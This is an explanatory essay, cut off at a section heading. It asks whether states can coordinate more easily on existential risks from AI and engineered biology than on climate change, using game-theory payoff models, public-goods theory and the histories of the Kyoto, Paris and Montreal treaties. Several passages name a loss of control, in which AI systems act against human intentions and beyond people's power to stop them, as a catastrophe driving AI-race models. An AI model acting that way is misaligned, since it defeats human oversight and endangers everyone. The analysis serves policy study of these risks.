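# Is it easier or harder to coordinate on existential risks from advanced technologies than on climate change?

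## What is being compared, and what would "easier" mean?

Climate policy is a long-running attempt to get nearly all states to restrain themselves for a shared benefit. Governments agreed on a framework convention in 1992 and have met to negotiate under it almost every year since 1995. Meanwhile, advanced technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered biology, have drawn attention because they might kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Containing these dangers would also take coordination, meaning that states or firms adjust their actions so that all end up better off than if each acted alone.

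Climate change is a natural basis for predicting how well states will coordinate on existential risks from advanced technologies, but it supports more than one prediction. Progress on emissions has been slow, and coordination on AI or weapons could be harder still, because states that compete over them may trust one another even less than they do over coal. But climate change may also be an unusually difficult problem, because emissions come from power stations, farms and cars all over the world, whereas relatively few laboratories can build the most dangerous technologies. Choosing between these predictions requires knowing what sort of benefit each kind of safety is and what would count as success in providing it.

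### Existential risks and catastrophic ones

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The concept comes from philosophy. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from one person, through a region and the whole living population, to almost all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable, through endurable, to crushing, which means death or a lasting and drastic fall in the quality of life. A risk is existential when it is crushing and affects almost all future generations. Extinction is the clearest example, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might also qualify.

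Bostrom borrows an example from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, Parfit thought, see the biggest gap between peace and the 99% war. Parfit put it between 99% and 100%, because survivors could rebuild and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years. Economists can write the same point as a formula. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, total welfare W is

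W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) S(t) dt

where c(t) is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing that people get from it, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and S(t) equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A war or a depression pushes c(t) down for some years, after which it recovers. Extinction sets S(t) to 0 for good, and everything that would have followed drops out of the sum.

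Four technologies matter most for the comparison. Frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, could lead to a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. Engineered pathogens are germs altered to spread or kill more effectively than natural ones. Mirror life, which nobody has yet made, would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. It is unclear whether even a full nuclear war would end humanity, but nuclear weapons are the oldest of the four technologies, and states have a long record of restraint over them.

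Climate change usually appears in this literature as a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one. Warming can kill very large numbers of people and make whole regions unliveable, but humanity survives it in most projections, so in Leigh's formula c(t) falls while S(t) stays at 1. Bostrom does not list climate among the biggest existential risks, which he expects to come from future technologies such as machine intelligence and advanced biotechnology. The distinction is not sharp, however. Leigh counts catastrophic climate change among the things that made human extinction a real possibility in the twentieth century, and nobody can rule out a very bad outcome at the far end of the range. The harm from warming is also much more certain than the harm from any of the four technologies, so calling it "catastrophic" is no reason to consider it less urgent.

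### Public goods and free riding

A stable climate and a low risk of extinction are both global public goods. They benefit every country, including those that did not help provide them, because no country can be excluded and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such goods with those that have only one of these two properties. Ocean fish stocks are open to all, but each catch leaves fewer fish. A satellite network can serve another user at no loss to the rest, but its owner can refuse access. AI systems are more like the satellite network, since a firm can withhold them and a government can restrict their export. A few firms or countries can therefore keep the gains from a technology, even though everyone benefits from making it safe.

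Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. Within a country, the state deals with this by compulsion. It taxes people to pay for an army, for example, because voluntary gifts would not suffice. Economist Scott Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) starts from the fact that no world government can compel countries in the same way. Countries join treaties voluntarily, so any agreement among them has to give each member its own reasons to comply.

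Most of the people who would gain from humanity's survival do not exist yet and cannot pay for it, so Bostrom concludes that even a world state would capture only a small fraction of the benefit of reducing existential risk. Climate policy has a milder version of this problem, because those who pay for early cuts in emissions will not live to see most of the results.

### Two games: the cap swap and the fallen tree

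The temptation to free ride varies in strength, and game theory offers two simple models of how much it matters. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example in which Bill owns a blue cap, Rose owns a red one, and each would rather have the other's. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it, without knowing the other's choice. Suppose that each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2.

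In a stag hunt, each player does best to show restraint if they expect the other to do so, and to defect if they don't. The name comes from a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but need each other to bring down a stag. Suppose a tree has fallen across two neighbours' shared drive. Clearing it takes both of them and is worth 3 to each. A neighbour who turns up alone gets 0, and one who stays in bed gets 1 whatever the other does.

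| What happens | Own payoff, cap swap (prisoner's dilemma) | Own payoff, fallen tree (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| Only the other cooperates | 3 | 1 |
| Neither cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| One cooperates alone | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the other person cooperates. Bill expects 2p from handing over the cap and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, from keeping it. Keeping it is better by 1 at every value of p, so Bill should keep it however much he trusts Rose. A neighbour expects 3p from going out to the tree and a certain 1 from staying in bed, and so should go when p is above one third. According to a reference entry from the Swiss university EPFL, the formal difference between the two games is the number of equilibria, outcomes from which neither player gains by switching alone. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual defection, while the stag hunt has two, one of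 which is mutual cooperation.

Two countries in a stag hunt mainly need assurance about each other. Open communication, formal or informal, can provide it, as the essay *The Stag Hunt* argues. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk is not enough, and somebody has to change the payoffs. Suppose that anyone who takes a cap without giving one must pay a fine of 2. The reward for cheating drops from 3 to 1, which is less than the 2 from an honest swap, so the cap swap becomes a stag hunt. Countries changed the payoffs in a similar way with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Earth stewardship* describes how its members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Negotiators can therefore partly determine which game a problem resembles.

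### Three ways in which efforts add up

Public goods also differ in how countries' contributions combine. The amount the world gets may equal the sum of the contributions, the smallest contribution, or the largest.

The effect of emissions cuts depends on their total across countries, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Countries can therefore make progress without everyone taking part. Anomaly (2009), in *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's 2007 book of the same name, notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make a difference. This also encourages free riding, since most countries can tell themselves that their own share hardly matters.

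Economists call something a weakest-link good when its supply depends on whoever contributes least. Disease eradication is the standard example, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. Abstaining from a dangerous technology can work the same way. According to Bostrom, managing the climate may need cooperation from the great majority of industrialised and industrialising countries, while giving up a dangerous line of research may need it from every state, since "a single defector could annul any benefits of collaboration".

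But weakest-link problems also discourage free riding, because nobody else's effort makes up for one's own neglect. Theory predicts the least free riding for weakest-link goods, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in the laboratory. Smallpox eradication is the great success outside the laboratory. By the figures that Barrett cites, it cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease would have, and it saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Once every other country had got rid of smallpox, the last one had a strong reason of its own to do the same, which made eradication closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Even so, the campaign nearly failed, in part for lack of money.

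This encouragement may not fully carry over to dangerous technologies. No government wanted to keep smallpox circulating at home, but some will want powerful AI or a biological weapon. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reproduces a table from Barrett's book that puts such cases in a separate category, "mutual restraint", with nuclear non-proliferation and bans on biotechnology research as examples. Restraint needs no shared budget, but it is hard to enforce. Not every case of restraint has a weakest link in the strict sense. One more nuclear-armed state makes the world more dangerous without cancelling the value of all the others' abstention, whereas one release of a sufficiently lethal and contagious organism might cancel it.

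When the good is an invention or a single project, such as deflecting an asteroid, the outcome depends on the largest contribution. Suppose that developing a method for making AI systems safe costs C, and that the country with most to gain values it at B₁. If B₁ is greater than C, that country will probably pay for the work whatever the others do, as happened in the United States with polio vaccines. If C is greater than B₁ but smaller than the combined benefit to all countries, several countries have to pool their money, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Grace puts the technical problems of AI safety in this class and expects governments to make a serious attempt at them if they are not in a race, meaning a contest in which being first brings a large gain and competitors give up some safety for speed.

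An invention still has to reach the people who need it. Polio vaccines date from the 1950s, but half a century later the World Health Organization was still trying to eliminate the disease from every country, a weakest-link task. A safety method that was expensive or slowed its users down would face the same problem, even if its inventors gave it away. They might also hesitate to share it because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, and a government may not want to give a rival that advantage.

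### Reaching an agreement, keeping it, and whether it is enough

"Easier" can mean that states are more likely to reach an agreement, that they are more likely to keep it, or that keeping it is more likely to be enough to prevent the harm. A treaty can achieve one of these without the others. Barrett grants that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, succeeded in entering into force. But negotiators had diluted it to attract members, the United States still stayed out, and Barrett expected it to have little or no effect on global emissions even if every member complied.

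A starker example is the International Health Regulations, which in the early 2000s required countries to report outbreaks of only plague, cholera and yellow fever. When SARS, a new respiratory disease, broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. The regulations had not required China to report it. They were easy for states to accept and follow because they required so little, and they failed to protect states for the same reason.

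A count of signatures is therefore poor evidence that coordination is going well. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* takes a stricter test from earlier work on climate agreements, which is whether countries have reason to join with deep commitments, to stay in and to comply. The same test applies to a treaty on AI or pathogens. A treaty that passes may still not commit countries to doing enough.

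The two problems differ most on this last point. Partial success always helps with climate change, because each tonne a country does not emit slightly reduces the eventual warming, and governments that miss one target can still aim for the next. They cannot try again after an existential catastrophe. A partial agreement can still help by lowering the odds of one, but the remaining risk accumulates over time. Bostrom notes that the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, which comes to about 9.5% over a century. An agreement that halved the yearly figure for the whole century would still leave a chance of nearly 5%.

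## How well has the world coordinated on climate change?

Governments have concluded three main climate treaties, but they have been much better at reaching agreement than at committing to large enough emissions cuts. Nearly every country joined the 1992 framework convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement, yet the world now emits about two thirds more carbon dioxide (CO2) from fossil fuels and cement than it did in 1992. Many of the same governments did far better with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which shows that environmental treaties can succeed. Much of the difference lies in the incentives each treaty gave its members.

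### From Rio to Kyoto

In 1992, governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro. It set the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would avoid dangerous interference with the climate, but did not define that level. All members agreed to report their emissions, and the industrialised ones accepted a non-binding aim of returning theirs to 1990 levels by 2000, which the United States and some others missed. But the light obligations attracted almost every state, and the US Senate approved the convention within months.

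The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. China, India and other developing countries had no limits, on the argument that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should act first. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty on those terms. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate for approval, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada joined, far exceeded its limit and gave notice in 2011 that it would leave.

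The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their limits for 2008 to 2012, some by buying credits from abroad. But Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours could comply without doing anything, because their emissions had collapsed along with their economies in the early 1990s, before the protocol existed. Meanwhile, emissions were growing fastest where no limits applied. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025), growth in fossil CO2 peaked at around 3% a year in the 2000s, driven by China. Japan and Russia took no limits in Kyoto's second round, which ran from 2013 to 2020 and came into legal force on its last day.

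### Pledge and review

Members of the Paris Agreement share the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying for 1.5°C. The agreement does not assign them limits, so each country decides for itself what to contribute. Every five years, each must submit a new pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, which should go further than its last. Countries also report their emissions and progress, and outside experts review the reports. Every five years, starting in 2023, all members compare their combined efforts with the temperature goal in a "global stocktake", in time to inform their next pledges.

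The Paris Agreement legally requires countries to submit pledges and reports, but not to meet the targets they pledge. A country that misses its target faces no penalty, and the agreement's compliance committee must be "non-punitive". The negotiators were betting that countries would join a treaty that let them choose their own targets, and that publicity and peer pressure would then push those targets up.

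The Paris Agreement has 195 parties, but the evidence that it pushes them to strengthen their pledges is much weaker. Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, but only 60 parties had produced one by the end of September, according to the UN press release in NewClimate Institute's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). More pledges arrived over the following year, but the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) judged that they made a negligible difference to projected warming, according to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026).

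The United States has also shown that countries can easily leave climate agreements. It withdrew from the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined three months later under President Biden and withdrew again in January 2026. That same month, President Trump also ordered the country to leave the framework convention, which takes effect one year after formal notice. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to UNEP figures in The Straits Times' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action, UN chief warns*.

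### Emissions and projected warming in late 2026

Fossil CO2 emissions are projected to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives an uncertainty range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, and attributes the projected drop mainly to the war with Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and reduced oil emissions by 1.9%. Annual emissions have fallen only twice before in this century, in the recession of 2009 and the pandemic of 2020, according to Boston 25 News' *Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops, but scientists cite the Iran war* (2026), and both times they recovered. With deforestation and peat fires included, total CO2 emissions will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

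The longer trend is more encouraging. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before. But warming depends on the CO2 that accumulates in the atmosphere, so the problem still gets worse each year even when emissions grow more slowly. At the current rate, the world will use up its carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C in less than four years.

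UNEP compares pledges with goals every year in its Emissions Gap Report. The 2026 edition, as summarised in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), projects warming of up to 2.8°C by 2100 if current policies continue. Meeting every pledge in full would lower that to 2.6°C, and meeting countries' long-term net-zero targets as well would lower it to about 2.1°C. UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid a substantial overshoot of 1.5°C. The best path it considers peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That path requires global emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15%, even if governments keep them.

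### Consensus and the failure in Antalya

Members of the convention meet each year at a Conference of the Parties (COP), which decides by consensus. In practice, a text passes only if no country objects. Most UN bodies allow a vote in at least some circumstances, as Grist notes, and the climate negotiators originally planned to do the same. Their draft rule 42 allowed a two-thirds majority vote as a last resort. Before the first COP in 1995, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other members of the oil producers' cartel OPEC began to argue against this provision, according to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision making in UN climate negotiations*. Governments could not settle the dispute, so they agreed to apply all the draft rules except that one, according to a document from the UNFCCC secretariat, and they have done so ever since.

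COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overarching decision, for the first time since Copenhagen in 2009. Turkey, which presided, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, who led the negotiations, had proposed an "Antalya Pact" to sum up what governments collectively intended to do. The hardest dispute was over whether to repeat COP28's 2023 commitment to transition away from fossil fuels. Russia ruled out any mention of fossil fuels, and Saudi Arabia wanted a prominent role for carbon capture, according to Business Standard's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026). The final draft met both demands. The European Union, Norway, Panama and several island states then rejected it, while China, India, the Arab Group and the African Group accepted it, according to Exame's *União Europeia diz não, e COP31 fica sem acordo político*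 (2026).

Neither version could pass by consensus, because Russia and Arab countries would have vetoed a text that named fossil fuels and European countries would have vetoed one that didn't. In earlier years the EU and the most vulnerable countries had usually accepted a weak text to keep the process moving, but this time they did not.

It is less clear that a vote would have helped. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a coalition of more than 130 parties that rejected the draft because it omitted fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, which is critical of rich countries' climate diplomacy, dispute that number in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026) and blame the EU for threatening to walk out. By their count, the groups that did not back the EU's demand include more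 than 100 developing countries. If they are right, a majority vote might have adopted the weaker text. Voting would stop a handful of states from blocking everybody else, but it could not make the losing side cut its emissions. Reform is in any case unlikely soon because, as Bowen said in National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*, "you also need consensus to change consensus". Goodfellow's *The COP we need* (2026) records that Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment to the convention, which COP31 set aside on its opening day.

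The pact's failure at Antalya did less practical damage than the headlines suggested. No pledge lapsed, and a cover decision would not have obliged anyone to burn less coal. Governments still adopted decisions on many separate items. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that, outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed up to a goal of meeting 35% of final energy demand with electricity by 2035. Antalya is strong evidence that nearly 200 governments struggle to agree on a direction, but weaker evidence about future emissions.

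### Treaties or cheaper technology?

Projected warming has fallen since the Paris Agreement, but the size of the fall depends on the starting point. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, credits the agreement with helping to lower projections from almost 5°C to 2.6°C. The first figure is close to the top of the 3.7 to 4.8°C range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave in 2014 for a world with no further climate policy, and the second assumes that every government keeps its pledge. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* puts projected warming at 3 to 3.5°C at the time of Paris and 2.8°C under current policies, a fall of 0.2 to 0.7°C. Even this slightly overstates the progress, because some of the recent fall comes from revised methods.

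Cheaper technology clearly accounts for much of the progress. Prices of solar panels and lithium batteries each fell by nearly 90% in the 2010s, and Stiell says that solar power has grown seven times faster than experts expected a decade ago. Solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the extra emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025.

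The treaties also deserve some credit for the technology. UNEP says Paris played a key part in spurring renewable energy and national targets, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Kyoto limits gave European governments a reason to subsidise solar power while it was expensive, and their subsidies created the market that Chinese manufacturers grew to supply. But Germany introduced its most important subsidy in 2000, five years before Kyoto came into force, and China built its solar industry without any emissions limit. China accounts for half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles now avoid worldwide, and its government also had industrial reasons to promote these technologies.

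Nobody can observe a world without the Paris Agreement, so any division of the credit is a judgement. The treaties probably helped mainly by giving governments a common direction and a regular occasion to announce policies, and probably had little direct effect on what countries were willing to pay. Recently, new pledges have changed projections much less than new technology has. Cheap solar panels also needed very little coordination. As with the polio vaccine, a few countries paid most of the cost of developing them, and others then adopted them because it suited their own interests.

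### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these chemicals in fridges, spray cans and foams. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

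At first the Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century, which many scientists thought was too little. Its members tightened it repeatedly. In 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Every UN member state eventually joined. The world has eliminated about 99% of the substances the treaty controls, and scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Since CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, the treaty has prevented several times more warming than the first round of the Kyoto Protocol aimed to prevent.

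Ozone depletion was in some respects an easier problem than climate change. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, mostly in the United States and Europe, and one American firm, DuPont, accounted for about a quarter of world output. In 1986 DuPont announced that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A global phase-out would then reduce sales of its old product but help it sell the new ones. The United States also had good reason to act alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts in CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and, even if no other country made them, prevent about $1.4 trillion in harm to the United States, mostly from skin cancer deaths.

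Poorer countries had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol because they had fewer cases of skin cancer to prevent, and they wanted affordable fridges. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich members set up a fund in 1990 to pay the additional cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals.

### Why Montreal changed the incentives and Kyoto did not

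Barrett gives most weight to trade. The protocol banned its members from trading CFCs, and products that contained them, with countries outside it. A simple model shows how this could change a country's decision. Suppose that a country has 100 trading partners, that its trade with each in the affected goods is worth 0.1, and that giving up CFCs costs it 4. Leave out the benefit to the ozone layer, since one small country's cuts barely affect it. If n of the partners have joined, the country can trade with those n by joining, or with the other 100 − n by staying out. Joining pays when

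0.1n − 4 > 0.1(100 − n)

which means when n is above 70. Below that number each outsider prefers to stay out, and above it each prefers to come in. The trade ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as the fine did in the cap swap.

Two other parts of the treaty helped bring in enough countries to pass the tipping point. The fund helped with the cost of switching, and in the model a payment of 2 towards that cost lowers the tipping point from 70 to 60. The protocol also came into force only once at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first to ratify did not risk cutting themselves off from everyone else. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992 partly to protect its trade. Barrett argues that members could credibly threaten a trade ban because they would gain from carrying it out. Without a ban, CFC production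 could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

Under Kyoto, by contrast, a country that stayed out kept all its trade and might even attract factories from countries with limits, so each new member made staying out a little more attractive. Members that missed their targets were supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but Barrett pointed out that no one could force them to. A country that missed its target could instead ask for a looser limit next time, or leave, as Canada did.

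A trade ban might not have made Kyoto work. Fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and making nearly anything that countries trade produces emissions. A customs officer can check whether a fridge contains CFCs, but can't tell from a steel beam how much coal went into making it. The ozone negotiators faced a smaller version of this problem when they considered restricting goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronics. They dropped the idea as impractical.

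Climate negotiators in 1997 also had no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. Solar power and electric cars are now often the cheaper choice, so a government may cut those emissions for its own reasons, as the United States did with CFCs. Steel, cement and long-distance flights still have no cheap replacement, so governments are about as tempted to wait for others to cut those emissions as they were at Kyoto.

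## Do the two problems give countries the same incentives?

Both problems give countries a reason to carry on while others hold back, but the reasons differ. A country saves money if it keeps burning coal while others stop. With AI, a country may hope to dominate others by building more powerful systems while they stop, and may fear being dominated if it stops while a rival carries on. The argument for restraint is also stronger with AI, because a country that lost control of its own systems could be among the victims. Whether that argument outweighs the temptation to carry on depends largely on how likely leaders think such a catastrophe is.

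### Ten countries and one atmosphere

As an illustration, suppose ten countries share an atmosphere and each can pay 5 to cut its emissions. Each country's cuts bring a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, itself included. A country that acts alone pays 5 and gets 1 back, so it loses 4. If all ten act, each pays 5 and receives 10, a gain of 5.

A country's own cuts cost it 5 and bring it only 1, so it is 4 better off not cutting, whatever the other nine do. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. A smaller group can still gain by acting together. If six countries cut, each pays 5 and receives 6. But the four outsiders receive 6 without paying anything, and a member that left while the other five kept cutting would raise its gain from 1 to 5.

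Governments make this choice every year, which ought to help them cooperate. A country that stops cutting gets 9 in the first year, because the other nine are still cutting. If they respond by stopping too, it gets 0 a year after that instead of 5, so by the end of the second year it has 9 in total instead of 10. But the threat to stop is weak, because each of the nine gets 4 a year if they all keep cutting without the cheat and 0 if they all stop. They therefore have good reason not to punish it. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban did not have this weakness.

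### When cutting emissions pays for itself

If free riding were the main obstacle, nobody would cut emissions without a binding agreement, yet many countries, cities and companies have done so. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, concludes that the usual model misdescribes much of climate policy, and writes a country's gain from acting as

g = v × P(A) − c + b

where A is everyone's total effort, P(A) is the climate protection it produces, v is how much the country values that protection, c is the cost of its own cuts, and b is whatever benefit it keeps to itself, such as cleaner air, more secure energy or a new industry. The ten-country model sets b at 0 and fixes c at 5. Suppose instead that b is 2. Acting alone now loses 2 instead of 4, and if c falls below 3, every country gains by cutting even if no other country does.

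Early movers can bring c down for everybody else. In the 1980s California led the world in wind power and bought its turbines from Danish firms, which then interested their own government in the technology. Germany overtook California in 1996. By Hale's figures, California, Denmark and Germany spent about $3.6 billion on wind research and subsidies between 1970 and 2000, while the cost of wind power fell by 85%. China and Texas, neither of them known for green politics, later installed more of it than the pioneers. The pioneers' efforts made wind power more attractive to others, whereas in the ten-country model other countries' efforts never make a country's own cuts more attractive.

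Some governments would lose from an agreement even if every country kept to it, which Hale sees as a worse obstacle than free riding. An oil-rich government, for example, might value each country's cuts at only 0.3, so even if all ten countries acted, it would pay 5 for a benefit of 3. Unlike a free rider, which wants the agreement to succeed at others' expense, this government does not want an agreement at all, so threats to end it would not change what the government does. Industries that stand to lose can also push a government to oppose an agreement from which its country as a whole would gain.

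Hale's account fits electricity and cars much better than steel or cement. Where it fits, the climate problem gets easier as more countries act.

### A race between two rivals

The usual case for racing to build powerful AI rests on a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this case, which they reject, in *Against racing to AGI*. Two powers each decide whether to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing gives each power a higher payoff whatever its rival does, 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, when they could have had 3 by holding back.

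This dilemma is harsher than the climate one because a country can be left behind. If one of the ten countries stops cutting its emissions, the other nine each drop from 5 to 4, but if one of two rivals breaks a truce on AI, the other drops from 3 to 0, its worst possible result. A government tempted to cheat on climate mostly wants to save money, while a government in an AI race may cheat because it fears the other side will.

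These payoffs leave out the risk that racing ends in disaster. Suppose a loss of control is worth −6 to each side, whichever side causes it, and its chance is zero if neither races, 15% if one does and 25% if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat only the order of their payoffs as meaningful, so the exact results are again illustrative.

| What happens | Payoff without the catastrophe | Payoff with it |
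|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Racing alone | 4 | 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 6 = 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0 |
| Left behind | 0 | 0.85 × 0 − 0.15 × 6 = −0.9 |

The dilemma has become a stag hunt. If the rival holds back, a country now does better by holding back too (3 rather than 2.5). If the rival races, the country still does better by racing (0 rather than −0.9). Each side therefore needs strong assurance that the other will hold back. With these payoffs, holding back is the better bet only for a country that is at least 64% sure its rival will do the same, whereas the neighbours with the fallen tree needed to be only one third sure of each other.

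The change from one game to the other depends on q, the chance that a country racing alone causes a catastrophe. Racing alone is worth 4(1 − q) − 6q, or 4 − 10q, which falls below the 3 from mutual restraint once q passes 10%. A government that puts the risk at 15% would therefore respect a truce if it trusted its rival to do the same. A government that puts it at 5% expects 3.5 from racing alone, so it races even if its rival is certain to hold back. If the more cautious government foresees this, it races too, because it expects 0 from racing and −0.9 from holding back. One sceptical government is therefore enough to make both sides lose a result that the cautious government values at 3.

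Climate sceptics do less damage to other countries' cooperation. A government that thinks global warming is a hoax will not cut emissions, but other countries' cuts are worth as much as before. President Trump has called both global warming and the fear of AI a hoax, according to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, and in September 2026 he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, thinks Chinese leaders do not regard AI as an existential threat either. He attributes this to Chinese companies' limited computing power, which makes the point at which AI improves itself beyond human control look a long way off to them. President Xi Jinping did warn of a "loss of control" in June 2026, as CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports, but his government has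 also rejected calls to slow down. Public statements are a poor guide to what leaders privately believe, but little in these suggests that both governments put the risk well above 10%.

Some of politicians' arguments for racing fit either game. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. That is a reason to race if China is racing, and a player in a stag hunt would agree, but it does not settle what the United States should do if China were willing to stop.

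### Does a second racer add to the danger?

A country that expects its rival to race has to consider how much safer staying out would make the world. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) shows how much this matters by considering two players who can each start a process in which AI systems build better AI systems. One can reproduce its results by assuming that starting the process gives a player a benefit of 1 and both players an expected loss of r.

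Suppose that the risks add up, so that two such processes reduce each player's payoff by 2r. When r is ¾, a player who starts alone gets ¼, but if both start, each gets −½, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 1½, starting always leaves a player worse off by ½, so neither has any reason to start. Now suppose that a second process adds no risk to the first. With r still at 1½, a player who starts alone gets −½, so neither wants to go first. But once one player has started, the other can move from −1½ to −½ by joining in, which makes the game a stag hunt. According to the paper, the truth probably lies between these extremes, as the assumed risks of 15% and 25% do.

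According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), when the winner of an AI race takes nearly everything and all players share the catastrophe, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, the prospect of mutual destruction holds both sides back. The race between two rivals matches the paper's result in the extreme case where a second racer adds no risk, so that the chance of catastrophe is 15% whether one country races or both do. Facing a rival that is certain to race, a country gets 0.8 by joining in and −0.9 by holding back, a difference of 1.7. If the catastrophe were worth −6,000 instead of −6, both figures would be far lower, but the difference would still be 1.7, because holding back does nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

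If a second racer does add risk, the size of the catastrophe matters again. With a risk of 15% for one racer and 25% for two, joining the race adds ten percentage points to the chance of disaster. Once the catastrophe is worse than −15, that added risk outweighs everything the country could gain, and the country should hold back even if its rival races. Extinction could well be that bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, though they take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. Much therefore depends on whether each project is a separate source of danger, which is partly a technical question. If all the danger comes from whoever gets there first, staying out protects nobody unless it also slows the leader.

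### A prize that might last for ever

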